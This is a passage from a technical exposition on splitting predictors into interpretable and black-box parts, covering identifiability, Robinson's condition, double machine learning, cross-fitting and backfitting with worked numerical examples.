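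On real data we rarely know the true coefficients, but we can sometimes see the overlap directly. In Wang and Zhou's model of diabetes data, the black-box part consisted of boosted trees, which are small trees fitted one after another to the remaining errors. At one setting of the penalties, the sparse linear part, the black-box part and their sum all had correlations of 0.55 to 0.6 with the outcome. Correlation ignores scale, so we would see this if the two parts were roughly scaled copies of the same function. With a heavier penalty on the linear part, its correlation with the outcome dropped sharply. The apparent importance of the linear effects therefore depended partly on the penalty.

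### Reading the coefficients

Because neural networks depend on the seed, analysts often train several times and keep the results that recur. *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (2025), which concerns a different kind of model, displays a coefficient only if its average over the runs is more than 1.95 times its standard deviation between runs. This rule helps find coefficients that depend mostly on the seed, but passing it proves little when the two parts of the split overlap. In the gradient-descent example, if b₀ and m₀ vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the final slope averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.07. It passes easily, even though it is about half the true slope in every run. Varying the architecture or the learning speed as well would be a harder test.

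An input whose coefficient is near zero may still have a large effect through the black-box part. This matters in lending, where a bank may have to show how its model treats a characteristic such as a borrower's age. The bank could truthfully report a tiny coefficient for age even if the complete model depends heavily on age. In *findr*, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) add a neural network to a logistic regression for credit risk. They warn that when both parts can represent the same signal, a coefficient may reflect an arbitrary split of the fitted variation between them.

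Medina-Olivares and colleagues propose a check that can catch a coefficient with the wrong sign, but not one that has the right sign and the wrong size. They change one input slightly in the direction that, according to its coefficient, increases the risk of default. Then they count how often the complete model's estimate of the risk goes down instead. They designed the check for a model with orthogonal parts, but it works for any split. If h(x) = 2x is split into an interpretable part with slope −1 and a black-box part with slope 3, the estimate goes down every time. With slopes of 0.1 and 1.9 it never does, although the coefficient is twenty times too small.

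Some systems now show their users only a simple equation. In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents designed regression models that other AI agents could understand from a printed description. In eight of the ten selected designs, the agents had optimized the display separately from the predictor. HingeEBM, for example, prints a single slope for a bent curve but predicts with a more exact model. Such a slope can be a reasonable summary of the whole predictor, unlike a slope left over from an arbitrary split, but someone who sees only the equation cannot tell which kind it is. Singh and colleagues tested the descriptions by having a language model read one and answer questions such as how much the prediction changes when an input rises by one unit. In the *deepregression* example, a reader who saw only the slope of 0.907 would get that question wrong, because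 the combined prediction rises by about 2. A test like this can catch errors of size as well as sign.

Measures of how much of a prediction is interpretable also depend on the split. In the 2x example, the variance of f divided by the variance of h is b²/4, which is 25 percent for b = 1, 100 percent for b = 2 and 225 percent for b = 3. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) calculates a ratio for each borrower in a model that adds a correction from boosted trees to a logistic regression. It labels a prediction "fully interpretable" if the ratio is at least 0.9 and "ML-driven" if it is below 0.7. Fitting the regression first selects one split, but a different split of the same probability could change the label. The paper also notes that borrowers the regression rates as high-risk tend to be labelled "fully interpretable" simply because the ratio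 uses probabilities.

The usual standard errors do not reveal this problem. A standard error describes how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample around a fixed target, and here there is no fixed target. If we treat the fitted network in the *deepregression* example as known, subtract it from the outcomes and regress the rest on x, the slope is about 0.91 with a standard error of 0.03, so the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.85 to 0.97. With more data, the interval would shrink around whatever slope training happened to produce. If we instead let the network's linear portion vary along with b, the calculation fails because two of its columns are identical, so the matrix we need to invert has no inverse. That failure is more informative than the narrow interval because it shows that the data do not determine b, but software that adds a penalty or treats the network as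 fixed will hide it.

Finally, splits that agree on the data may disagree elsewhere. If the stay at the hospital with patients aged 40 to 90 rises by a day for each decade above 40, a line and a ten-leaf tree that imitates it never differ by more than 6 hours within this age range. For a patient aged 100, the line predicts 6 extra days, but the tree repeats the value of its last leaf, 4.75 days. A model that divides the effect equally between them predicts about 5.4. Similarly, if a second hospital uses only the interpretable part, perhaps because it does not record the other inputs of the black box, its predictions will depend on how the effect was divided between the two parts, even though this made no difference to predictions at the first hospital.

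### When accurate predictions are enough

Rügamer, Kolb and Klein say that the ambiguity in the split is irrelevant for prediction but prevents interpretation. Wang and Zhou tested a linear function combined with a smooth function from a class that contains all the linear ones. With 50 observations and five inputs, the prediction error was small in every setting they tried.

Removing the overlap during training can make predictions worse. On an airfoil benchmark data set, Rügamer reports a mean squared error of 14 for a semi-structured network trained freely and 113 for one kept orthogonal throughout training. The difference was much smaller on most of the other five data sets, and there was none on one about forest fires. Similarly, Takeishi points out that the correct value of a scientific parameter in a physical model does not necessarily give the best predictions.

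The reply is sufficient if people use only the sum of the two parts and use it on cases like those in the training data. A hospital that wants to know how many beds it will need next week can ignore the split and check everything that matters to it by comparing predicted and actual stays. It should still watch for patients outside the age range in the data, as with any flexible predictor.

Accuracy is not enough when someone reports the coefficients, uses them to defend a decision, or applies f in another setting without g. It is no evidence that the coefficients are right, because a model with slopes of −1 and 3 is exactly as accurate as one with slopes of 2 and 0.

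We can answer some questions about an input without splitting the predictor. For example, we can raise every patient's age by a year, leave the rest of each record unchanged, and average the change in h. In the 2x example, raising x by one changes h by 2 whichever split we choose, because the calculation uses only h. The slope in f depends on the split, so h does not determine it until some further condition fixes the split. The average change in h describes the fitted predictor rather than the causes of long stays, and some of the altered records may not resemble any real patient's.

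## Does it help if the two parts use different inputs?

The black boxes in the last section could imitate the interpretable part because they received the same inputs. An obvious remedy is to give the two parts different ones. The simplest predictor of this kind is the partially linear model,

Y = bX + g(Z) + ε.

Here X is only the input whose coefficient we want to interpret, Z is all the other inputs, and g can be any function of Z. The noise ε has mean zero given any values of X and Z. In the hospital example, X might be age and Z the rest of the record.

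Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, give an example from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Economists wanted to know how the reward for a task affects the time it takes to fill. Y is the logarithm of that time, X is the logarithm of the reward, and Z includes the text of the task description. Nobody can specify in advance how the wording affects a task's appeal, so g has to be flexible. But b is a single number, roughly the percentage change in filling time associated with a 1 percent higher reward.

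However, the model is less flexible overall. It can't represent a curved effect of X, or an effect of X that differs between patients with different Z. If length of stay jumps at age 65, a forest that receives age can learn the jump, but a partially linear model with age as X can't, unless something in Z happens to track age.

### Robinson's condition

Separate inputs don't guarantee a unique split. If the hospital removes age from the forest's inputs but leaves in date of birth, the forest can still calculate age, so the split is not unique, as in the 2x example. *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression* (Robinson, 1988) gives the exact condition for uniqueness. Let m(Z) be the average of X among cases with the same Z, which is the best prediction of X from Z, and let V = X − m(Z) be the part of X that cannot be predicted from Z. The split is unique when the average of V² is greater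 than zero. With several X's, no weighted sum of them can be perfectly predictable from Z.

This is separability in another form. Let F contain the multiples of X, after subtracting its mean, and let G contain all functions of Z that average zero and have a finite variance. For any g in G,

E[X g(Z)] = E[m(Z) g(Z)],

because g(Z) is the same for all cases with the same Z, so we can replace X by its average among them. The right-hand side is at most ‖m‖‖g‖, and it reaches that value when g is a positive multiple of m. The largest cosine between X and a function of Z is therefore c = ‖m‖/‖X‖. Since V is orthogonal to m, we also have ‖X‖² = ‖m‖² + ‖V‖², and so

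1 − c² = E[Var(X | Z)] / Var(X).

The quantity 1 − c² is the share of the variance of X that remains, on average, once we know Z. Robinson's condition holds exactly when c is below 1, and the variance inflation is 1/(1 − c²).

The polynomials that begin at x² gave a split that was unique but unstable at every sample size. That cannot happen here. The closest imitation of X, the function m, is itself a member of G, so it either equals X or falls short of it by a definite amount. (The definite amount may still be tiny.)

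Robinson draws two consequences from this condition. First, b cannot include a constant, since g can absorb it. Second, the condition rules out the popular idea that f can contain the first few terms of a power series in some variable while g, an unrestricted function of the same variable, captures the rest.

But X and Z can be closely related without any overlap. Suppose we again have equal numbers of patients aged 50, 60 and 70, and u is their age in decades counted from 60. If X is u and Z is u², the black box receives how far a patient's age is from 60 but not whether it is above or below. The average of u is zero at both values of u², so c = 0. If instead X is u² and Z is u, the black box can compute X exactly, so c = 1. Robinson's version of this example has Z = X², and there the slope is identifiable as long as X takes both positive and negative values.

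### Partialling out

To estimate b without knowing g, average both sides of the model over all cases with the same Z. This gives E[Y | Z] = b m(Z) + g(Z). Subtracting it from the model leaves

Y − E[Y | Z] = bV + ε.

The unknown function g has dropped out. What remains is two prediction problems and a regression with one coefficient. With random forests, the steps are:

1. Train a forest to predict Y from Z, and subtract its predictions from Y.
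2. Train a second forest to predict X from Z, and subtract its predictions from X.
3. Regress the leftover Y on the leftover X, without a constant. The slope is the estimate of b.
4. To get the black-box part, train a third forest to predict Y − bX from Z, using the estimated b.

Robinson used weighted averages of nearby cases in place of forests. If we use linear regressions for the first two steps, the third gives exactly the coefficient of X in an ordinary regression of Y on X and Z. Ahrens and colleagues point out that this is an old result, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, so partialling out with forests extends what every multiple regression already does.

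For an example, let X and Z be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let Y = X + Z plus noise with variance 1. The true b is 1. The best prediction of X from Z is 0.8Z, and the best prediction of Y is 1.8Z. Consider a case with X = 2, Z = 1 and no noise, so that Y = 3. The leftover Y is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 and the leftover X is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. With exact predictions the two are equal in every such case, so the slope is 1. (Fitting the two parts one after the other would give 1.8 or 0.36, depending on the order.)

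The estimate is right on average but less precise than it would be without the correlation. After partialling out, 36 percent of the variance of X remains, so the variance of the estimate is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as large. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.053 rather than 0.032.

The unrestricted g doesn't cause this inflation. An ordinary regression of Y on X and Z has the same inflation, because the function of Z that best imitates X is a straight line. Robinson proves that in such cases partialling out is as precise, in large samples, as a regression that correctly assumes g is linear. Leaving g unrestricted does increase the variance when the true g is unlike m. In one of his simulated models, g is a multiple of Z², which is uncorrelated with X, while X and Z have a correlation of about 0.58. If we knew the shape of g, there would be no overlap with X. Otherwise we have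 to allow for functions of Z that resemble X, which makes the variance 1.5 times as large.

### Why the errors multiply

In practice, forests do not predict exactly. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) analyzes how these errors affect b. Its method is called double machine learning because it predicts both Y and X.

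They compare it with a shortcut: learn an estimate of g, subtract it from Y, and regress the rest on X. Flexible methods keep their predictions from chasing noise by pulling them towards the average, which makes them systematically wrong. In the shortcut, any such error in g that is correlated with X goes straight into the slope. In partialling out, the bias is approximately

E[(m̂ − m)(ĝ − g)] / E[V²],

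where the hats mark estimates. The error in g now matters only to the extent that the error in m goes along with it. If each is small, their product is much smaller.

We can work this out exactly in the two-variable example. Suppose every forest gets the right shape but shrinks its predictions towards zero by the same percentage. The estimates of b, whose true value is 1, are then as follows.

| Shrinkage of the forests | Shortcut | Partialling out |
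|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 1.008 | 1.0002 |

Going from 10 percent to 1 percent cuts the bias of the shortcut by a factor of ten and the bias of partialling out by a factor of about a hundred. When the forests are poor, the biases of the two methods differ much less.

Chernozhukov and colleagues ran a simulation with random forests in which g was a smooth function of a few variables, so it looked easy to learn. The shortcut's estimates were still far too high, while the partialled-out estimates on the same data were centred on the true value.

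For confidence intervals to be reliable, the bias of b has to shrink faster than its sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n. It does if the errors of both forests shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the usual benchmark. With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and the product of two errors of that size is 0.01, which equals 1/√n. Higher accuracy in one forest can also offset lower accuracy in the other. If an experimenter assigns X at random, for example, m is known, and the estimate of g only has to converge to the truth, at any rate.

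Ahrens and colleagues warn that forests with default settings may miss the n^(−1/4) benchmark. The proofs for forests assume particular tree depths and ways of drawing subsamples, and no known method reaches this rate for an arbitrary function of many inputs. When they reanalyzed the MTurk data, the estimates varied enough between learning methods to change the economic conclusion. They see no way to know beforehand which method to choose, and recommend robustness checks.

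In a small-sample simulation by Robinson, with ten inputs in Z, 200 cases and a true slope of 1, his simplest estimator was 0.17 too high on average. Its standard deviation was nearly five times that of a regression that used the correct formula, although large-sample theory predicts almost the same precision for both. He attributes both problems to the poor quality of the two preliminary regressions.

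### Cross-fitting

Using the same cases twice introduces a second source of bias. A forest trained on a patient's length of stay partly reproduces the noise in that patient's value, so subtracting the forest's prediction removes some of what we wanted to keep.

Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an artificial example in which the estimate of g for each training case moves a small fraction w of the way from the true value towards the actual outcome. Subtracting this estimate from Y also removes a fraction w of bX, so the slope comes out as (1 − w)b. Suppose w is n^(−0.4), which shrinks quickly compared with most errors of this kind. In the two-variable example with 10,000 cases, the slope is 0.025 too low, which is 1.5 standard errors. With a million cases it is only 0.004 too low, but that is 2.4 standard errors. The confidence interval shrinks faster than the bias, so it misses the true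 value more and more often.

The remedy is cross-fitting. We divide the cases at random into, say, five groups. For each group, we train the forests on the other four and use them to compute the leftovers for the cases in that group. We then pool all the leftovers and run the final regression. No forest is trained on the cases it predicts, yet every case contributes to the estimate of b. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five groups work better than two, probably because the forests have more training data. Because the result depends somewhat on the random division, they suggest repeating the procedure with several divisions and reporting the median.

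Chernozhukov and colleagues interpret b as a causal effect only if X is as good as randomly assigned among cases with the same Z. Otherwise, b describes an association that remains after adjusting for Z.

### Adding a black box to a clinical score

Sani and colleagues' predictor of intensive-care stays also gives the two parts entirely different inputs. To keep estimation manageable, their black-box part is an unrestricted function of one or a few weighted sums of its features. They estimate both the function and the weights from the data. In the hospital application, they used a single weighted sum.

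Sani and colleagues prove that their estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the right coefficients if the analyst has correctly modelled either the black-box function or the average of the interpretable features given the black-box inputs. This is again because the bias is a product, which is zero if either factor is zero. However, the proof assumes that the interpretable part, f, has the correct form. If a feature's true effect is curved but f is linear in that feature, getting both of the other models right does not help.

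They tested the method on simulated data sets of 2,000 cases. In the simplest setting, its root mean squared error on new cases was 1.72, where noise alone would give 1. The error was 6.06 for linear regression and 5.03 for a sum of one curve per feature. In a harder setting, the errors were 9.9 for their method, 16.1 for linear regression and 10.4 for the sum of curves. In one variant of that setting, the sum of curves did slightly better than their method.

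These simulations are weak evidence about splitting. In the first setting, Sani and colleagues drew the interpretable and black-box features separately. In the second, the spread of one interpretable feature depends on a black-box feature, but its average does not. So c is 0 in both, and the simulations don't test the method on overlapping parts. Their measure of how well the method recovers the coefficients also doesn't depend on size or sign. If the true coefficients are 1 and −1, estimates of 0.5 and −0.5 get a perfect score, and so do −1 and 1.

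The hospital coefficients are close to those of a linear regression partly because the fitting procedure started from the regression coefficients and did not allow any of them to move by more than a fixed amount. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the split is stable than it would be without that constraint. Sani and colleagues also fitted a version with a different choice of features for the two parts. The coefficient for hypertension was −2.84 hours in that version but positive in the main one, so the sign of this small effect depends on which other features the model includes and which part uses them.

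### When the slope is not the same for everyone

Suppose that an extra decade of age adds 0.4 days to the stay after planned surgery and 2 days after emergency surgery. No single b is then correct. Partialling out still returns a number, namely

E[Cov(X, Y | Z)] / E[Var(X | Z)].

This is an average of the slopes at the different values of Z, weighted by the variance of X at each value. Suppose the two groups of patients are equally large, and the variance of age, in squared decades, is 1 in the planned group and 3 in the emergency group. The result is (1 × 0.4 + 3 × 2)/4 = 1.6 days per decade, whereas the unweighted average is 1.2. If all the planned patients were the same age, they would not affect b.

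*Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (2023) shows that this number, together with the matching g, gives the partially linear function closest to the true predictor in mean squared distance. So b still has an exact meaning as a projection, even though there is no true b. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (2025) derives weights of the same kind for ordinary regression and advises researchers to check which groups the weights emphasize. Anyone who wants the plain average of 1.2 has to estimate it directly. *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) does this by finding the slope at each value of Z and then averaging the slopes, weighted by how often each value occurs.

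If the effect of X is curved, the slope within each group is an average of the slopes along the curve, with most weight on the middle of the range of X. The weights are positive as long as the model for X given Z is right. If that model is wrong, some weights can be negative, according to *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024). The estimate could then lie outside the range of the slopes it averages, and might even be negative when X raises Y in every group.

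Another option is to let the slope vary with Z. In *Balancing Flexibility and Interpretability*, Masini and Medeiros (2025) model the outcome as a linear function of X whose intercept and slopes depend on Z. They estimate these coefficients with a modified random forest. Each tree sorts cases by Z, but each leaf contains a linear regression of Y on X instead of a single number. They use half of each tree's sample to choose the splits and the other half to fit the regressions, for much the same reason as in cross-fitting. A patient's coefficients are then averaged over the trees.

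Masini and Medeiros studied income growth in Brazilian municipalities between 1970 and 2000, using the logarithm of 1970 income as X and location as Z. A negative slope means poorer places were catching up. The slope they estimated varied a great deal across the country, in patterns that did not follow state borders.

This model requires stronger conditions on the data than the partially linear one. X and Z again cannot share any variables, but X now has to vary at every value of Z, whereas Robinson's condition requires only some variation on average. The estimates also converge slowly. In a simulation with three inputs in Z, at a point where the true slope was 2, the average error was 1.0 with 250 cases and still 0.55 with 1,000. The confidence intervals for the slopes contained the true value less often than they should. The model is also only partly interpretable, because we can read the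 slope for any one patient, but the rule that assigns slopes to patients is a forest. Masini and Medeiros offer tests of whether the slopes vary at all, which an analyst can use to check whether a single b is enough.

### When the other inputs nearly determine X

Robinson's condition can hold by a very small margin. In additive models, which sum one curve for each input, this happens when functions of the other inputs can nearly reproduce some function of one input. Statisticians call this concurvity, the nonlinear counterpart of collinearity, in which one input is nearly a weighted sum of the others.

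Z is more likely to predict X when it contains many inputs. A hospital record without the patient's age may still contain a pension status, a list of old diagnoses and the year of a first vaccination. Each indicates age only roughly, but a random forest can combine them. Every input we add to make g more accurate can also make m better at predicting X, which leaves less of the variation in X for estimating b.

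The two-variable example shows what happens as the correlation between X and Z rises. The last column again assumes that the forests shrink their predictions by 10 percent.

| Correlation of X and Z | Share of X left over (1 − c²) | Variance inflation | Estimate of b with imperfect forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.098 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 50 | 1.33 |

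So overlap increases the bias as well as the variance. With no correlation, there is nothing for the forest for X to fit and it makes no error, so the product of the two forests' errors is zero and there is no bias. In the other three rows the product is nearly the same, but we divide it by the leftover variance of X, which becomes very small as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.99, forests that are good enough at 0.8 give a slope that is a third too high. More data helps only if it also improves the forests.

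*Ill-Conditioned Orthogonal Scores in Double Machine Learning* (2025) reports that simulations of this situation have produced lopsided distributions of the estimates, unstable standard errors, and confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. It proposes a condition number, which measures how close the final step is to dividing by zero, to warn analysts when the usual intervals are uninformative.

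Partialling out also provides a rough check on the overlap. The share of the variance of X that the second forest explains, on cases it has not seen, estimates c². If that share is 0.98, the variance inflation is about 50. But an imperfect forest explains too little of the variance, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is. In the last row of the table, the forest explains 97 percent of the variance of X instead of 98, so an analyst would calculate an inflation of 34.

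Removing from Z the inputs that predict X so well reduces the variance inflation, but b then absorbs their effects. In the two-variable example at a correlation of 0.99, dropping Z altogether would give a precise estimate of 1.99, which is the effect of X plus nearly all of the effect of Z.

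## Does it matter which part is fitted first?

Partialling out takes two preliminary forests and a final regression. Many analysts use a simpler procedure, fitting one part to the outcomes and then the other part to the residuals. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) uses such a procedure, "LM+RF", which fits a linear model as the "primary part" and then trains a random forest on its residuals. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu, 2019) also combines a penalized regression with a forest. Fitting the forest first is just as easy to program, but it gives a different interpretable part.

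### One pass in either order

In the earlier two-variable example, X and Z have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and Y = X + Z plus noise with variance 1. The interpretable part is a multiple of X, and for now the black box receives only Z. We assume there is enough data to ignore sampling error.

If we fit the interpretable part first, its slope is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The extra 0.8 comes from Z, which rises by 0.8 on average when X rises by 1. The residual is Y − 1.8X = Z − 0.8X + ε. Since the best prediction of X from Z is 0.8Z, the black box learns Z − 0.64Z = 0.36Z.

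If we fit the black box first, it learns 1.8Z by the same reasoning. The leftover is then X − 0.8Z + ε, and regressing it on X gives a slope of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

Joint fitting chooses b and g together to minimize the average of (Y − bX − g(Z))². Because c is 0.8, the split is unique, and only b = 1 and g(Z) = Z reach the minimum, which is the noise variance of 1. Both one-pass predictors do worse. For example, 1.8X + 0.36Z differs from the true function by 0.8X − 0.64Z, which has a mean square of 0.23.

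The results change when the black box takes X as well as Z as input. If it is fitted second, it learns Z − 0.8X, which fully corrects the predictions but leaves the slope in f at 1.8. If it is fitted first, it learns X + Z and leaves only noise, so the slope in f is 0. Joint fitting no longer has a unique solution.

| Procedure | Slope, black box sees Z | Mean squared error | Slope, black box sees X and Z | Mean squared error |
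|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable part first | 1.8 | 1.23 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Joint | 1 | 1 | any | 1 |
| Black box first | 0.36 | 1.23 | 0 | 1 |

When the two parts have separate inputs, the kind of error in the slope depends on which part is fitted first. If a black box first removes everything Z can predict, it leaves bV + ε, where V is the part of X that Z cannot predict. Regressing this remainder on X gives a slope of b(1 − c²), which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. Partialling out regresses the same remainder on V instead and gives b. Fitting the interpretable part first adds an error of E[X g(Z)]/E[X²] to b, which can have any size and either sign.

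Claes, Huynh-Thu and Geurts (2023), in *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems*, built an example in which fitting the interpretable part alone tends to give its slope the wrong sign. The outcome is −0.5x₀ + x₁ plus noise with variance 0.25, and the interpretable part is a multiple of x₀. They chose the covariance of x₀ and x₁ so that a regression on x₀ alone has an expected slope of −0.5 + 2.25/2, or about +0.6. They trained models on ten data sets of 50 cases each. The results below are for models with a neural network as the black box, with slope errors given as a percentage of the true slope.

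| Procedure | Slope error, network without x₀ | Prediction error | Slope error, network with x₀ | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable part first | 224% | 0.74 | 224% | 0.30 |
| Alternating | 16% | 0.31 | 187% | 0.30 |
| Partial dependence | 26% | 0.29 | 26% | 0.30 |

When the network received x₀, all three procedures predicted equally well, so nobody could have picked out the wrong slopes from the prediction errors.

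"Alternating" means going back and forth between the parts, starting with the interpretable one. Claes and colleagues devised the partial-dependence procedure. They first train the black box on all inputs. For each value of x₀, they put that value into every record, leave the other inputs alone, and average the black box's predictions. They fit f to the resulting curve, retrain the black box on what f leaves unexplained, and repeat. In our two-variable example, if the black box has learned X + Z, its average prediction when X is set to x is simply x, because Z averages 0. The slope is therefore 1 despite the correlation between X and Z.

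This procedure avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the whole effect of x₀ belongs to f. It also needs good predictions for unusual records, such as a high x₀ with a low x₁, which may be why the slope error rose to 57 percent with random forests. It did worse than the other procedures on a different simulated problem with only 30 training cases.

Order can matter even when the inputs are independent. In another simulation by Claes and colleagues, with ten independent inputs and 300 training cases, the mean squared error of f was 0.18 when they fitted f first and 0.02 when they alternated between fitting f and fitting a network that did not receive f's inputs. If X and Z were uncorrelated in the two-variable example, a regression on X alone would have the right slope on average. But the effect of Z would double the noise variance, so the same precision would require twice as much data.

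### Going back and forth

Wang and Zhou fit both parts by minimizing a single quantity,

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² + L_f(f) + L_g(g).

The first term is the mean squared error of the sum. The penalties L_f and L_g grow with the size or complexity of each part, so raising one of them pushes the fit towards the other part. Minimizing over both parts at once can be hard, particularly if one is a regression and the other a set of trees. Wang and Zhou therefore alternate:

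1. Fit f to the outcomes, with its penalty.
2. Subtract f from the outcomes and fit g to the rest, with its penalty.
3. Subtract g from the outcomes and refit f to the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

In the two-variable example without penalties, fitting f first gives a slope of 1.8. The black box then learns 0.36Z, and refitting f to Y − 0.36Z gives a slope of 1 + 0.8 × 0.64, or about 1.51. The next two rounds give 1.33 and 1.21, and after ten rounds the slope is 1.01. If we fit the black box first, the slope of f starts at 0.36, rises to 0.59 and 0.74, and approaches 1. So when the split is unique, the order changes only the intermediate fits, provided that we continue for long enough.

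Each round leaves c², or 64 percent, of the error in the slope, because refitting f leaves a share c of the error passed on by g, and refitting g leaves a share c of the error passed on by f. *On the Convergence Rate of Decomposable Submodular Function Minimization* (2014) gives the same rate for alternating projections between any two lines or subspaces, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Wang and Zhou prove a matching bound for their penalized procedure. After m rounds, the error is at most c^(2m−6) times the error after the first round, with c computed from the sample. They checked the rate on their line-and-sine example, with 100 simulated data sets for each w.

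| w | c | Error left after each round, predicted (c²) | Observed | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.978 | 96% | 95% | 492 |
| 3 | 0.828 | 69% | 66% | 59 |
| 3.5 | 0.615 | 38% | 33% | 22 |
| 4 | 0.304 | 9% | 7% | 10 |

(These counts correspond to shrinking the error by a factor of roughly 10¹¹, which is much more than an analyst would need.)

When the fit converges slowly, stopping early can leave the slope wrong. At w = 2, the true slope is 1, but fitting the line first gives about 4.9, and after 50 rounds the slope is still about 1.4. By then the predictions are off by only 0.05 in root mean square, compared with noise of 0.32, so an analyst who watches the prediction error would probably have stopped already.

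When c equals 1, the projections still converge from every starting point, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, according to *The Method of Alternating Projections* (2018). This would apply to the polynomials that begin at x².

Statisticians know the procedure as backfitting. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani studied it in 1989 for additive models. Its advantage is speed. *Nonparametric inference for additive models estimated via simplified smooth backfitting* (2022) reports that, for one kind of additive model, computing time grows in proportion to the number of cases with backfitting, but with the cube of that number when using an explicit formula for the solution. Convergence is harder to prove for general smoothing methods. Xia (2009), in *A Note on The Backfitting Estimation of Additive Models*, still called the question unsolved, but proved convergence under a weak condition for one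 common smoother, a weighted average of nearby cases.

The 1989 result guarantees convergence to a solution of the least-squares equations, but if there are several, it does not determine which one. For example, suppose h = 2x and both parts can be any multiple of x. If we fit the interpretable part f first, it takes the whole slope of 2, leaving nothing for the black box g to fit. If we fit g first, it takes the whole slope and f gets 0. The split in this example depends entirely on which part is fitted first, and further rounds do not change it.

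### When a penalty makes the choice

Penalties can remove this dependence on the starting point. A penalty is strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as fast as some parabola, as a squared penalty does. Wang and Zhou prove that their procedure converges to a single pair of parts if either penalty is strongly convex, even when the data do not determine the split. Each round reduces the error to at most 2/(2 + γ) of its previous value, where γ measures the curvature.

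All splits with the same sum have the same squared error, so the first term of the objective is constant across them. With a strongly convex penalty added, only one of these splits minimizes the objective. The algorithm finds that split, but the penalties determine which one it is.

For h = 2x we can calculate it. Let f = bx and g = mx, let the average of x² be 1, and use the penalties L_f b² and L_g m², where L_f and L_g are now plain numbers. Ignoring noise, we minimize

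(2 − b − m)² + L_f b² + L_g m².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2 − b − m = L_f b = L_g m. So b and m are in the ratio L_g to L_f. When both penalties are small, b + m is almost exactly 2, and

b = 2 L_g/(L_f + L_g).

With equal penalties of 0.01, the interpretable part f has a slope of 1. Tripling the penalty on the black box raises that slope to 1.5, while tripling the penalty on f lowers it to 0.5. The predictions are nearly the same in all three cases. With no penalty on f, the interpretable part gets the whole slope of 2. Minimum-norm corrections to physical models use the same idea.

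With weak penalties, the procedure converges slowly. If both penalties are 0.01 and we start with f, the slope begins at 1.98 and each round removes about 2 percent of the remaining distance to its limit. After five rounds the slope is still 1.89, so the result depends much more on the order of fitting than on the penalties.

Something similar seems to have happened in Wang and Zhou's simulation with five inputs, where the smooth black-box part could also be linear. Over five rounds, the root mean square of the black-box part grew from 0.0034 to 0.0119, by about the same amount each time, while the prediction error fell only from 0.01714 to 0.01709. They conclude that one round is enough for a good solution. That is true of the predictions, but the black-box part showed no sign of levelling off. They also welcome the much larger size of the linear part, about 1.53, but this includes the constant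 term, which must account for most of it because the true function is always positive and varies little.

The journal version, *A Double Penalty Model for Ensemble Learning*, has an example with complete overlap. Both parts are linear functions of the same 64 predictors in the diabetes data, and only the penalties differ. The interpretable part uses the LASSO, which penalizes the absolute size of each coefficient and sets many of them to zero. The other part uses ridge regression, which penalizes the squares. (The paper calls this the elastic net, but the usual elastic net puts both penalties on a single set of coefficients.)

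If the penalties are λ|b| for the LASSO part and μm² for the ridge part, the first λ/(2μ) of every coefficient goes to the ridge part and the rest goes to the LASSO part. If λ/(2μ) is 0.5, a total of 2 splits into 1.5 for the LASSO part and 0.5 for the ridge part, and a total of 0.4 goes entirely to the ridge part. A reader of the interpretable LASSO part would see only the large effects, each 0.5 too small. The paper reports that some penalties put most of the explained variation into the interpretable part with almost no loss of accuracy, which is not surprising when both parts can express the same functions.

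### Two applications with boosted trees

Wang and Zhou applied the alternating procedure to two real data sets, with the LASSO as the interpretable part and xgboost, a program for boosted trees, as the black box. They varied the two penalties while holding their product constant, so a heavier penalty on the linear part meant a lighter one on the trees. At each setting, they computed the cross-validated correlation of the outcome with each part and with their sum.

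The first data set has 50 measurements of gut bacteria for 414 people, and the outcome is the logarithm of body mass index. Along most of the path, the trees correlated much more strongly with the outcome than the linear part did. The linear part did best when its penalty was between 0.01 and 0.1, and there the correlation for the sum of the two parts was still close to its maximum of nearly 0.5. In the second, the diabetes data set, the linear part did well only under a light penalty of about 0.01.

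Wang and Zhou mark a "best balance" on each path and call the choice for the microbiome data subjective. They also searched the full grid of penalties, and no combination raised a correlation by more than 0.015 over the best on the path. This supports using the path to find accurate predictors, but does not show that any point on it has the right coefficients. The convergence proofs also do not fully cover these applications, because they assume that each step finds the exact minimum within a convex class, while xgboost grows its trees greedily.

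### Partially interpretable estimators

Wang and colleagues train the two parts of their partially interpretable estimators (PIE) together. The interpretable part is a sum of smooth curves, one for each feature, with a penalty that can remove a feature's whole curve. The black-box part is a set of boosted trees, with a penalty on the number of leaves and on their squared values. Both parts start at zero. In each step, the algorithm first adjusts the curves slightly to improve the combined fit with the existing trees. It then fits one new tree to the remaining errors and adds a small fraction of it.

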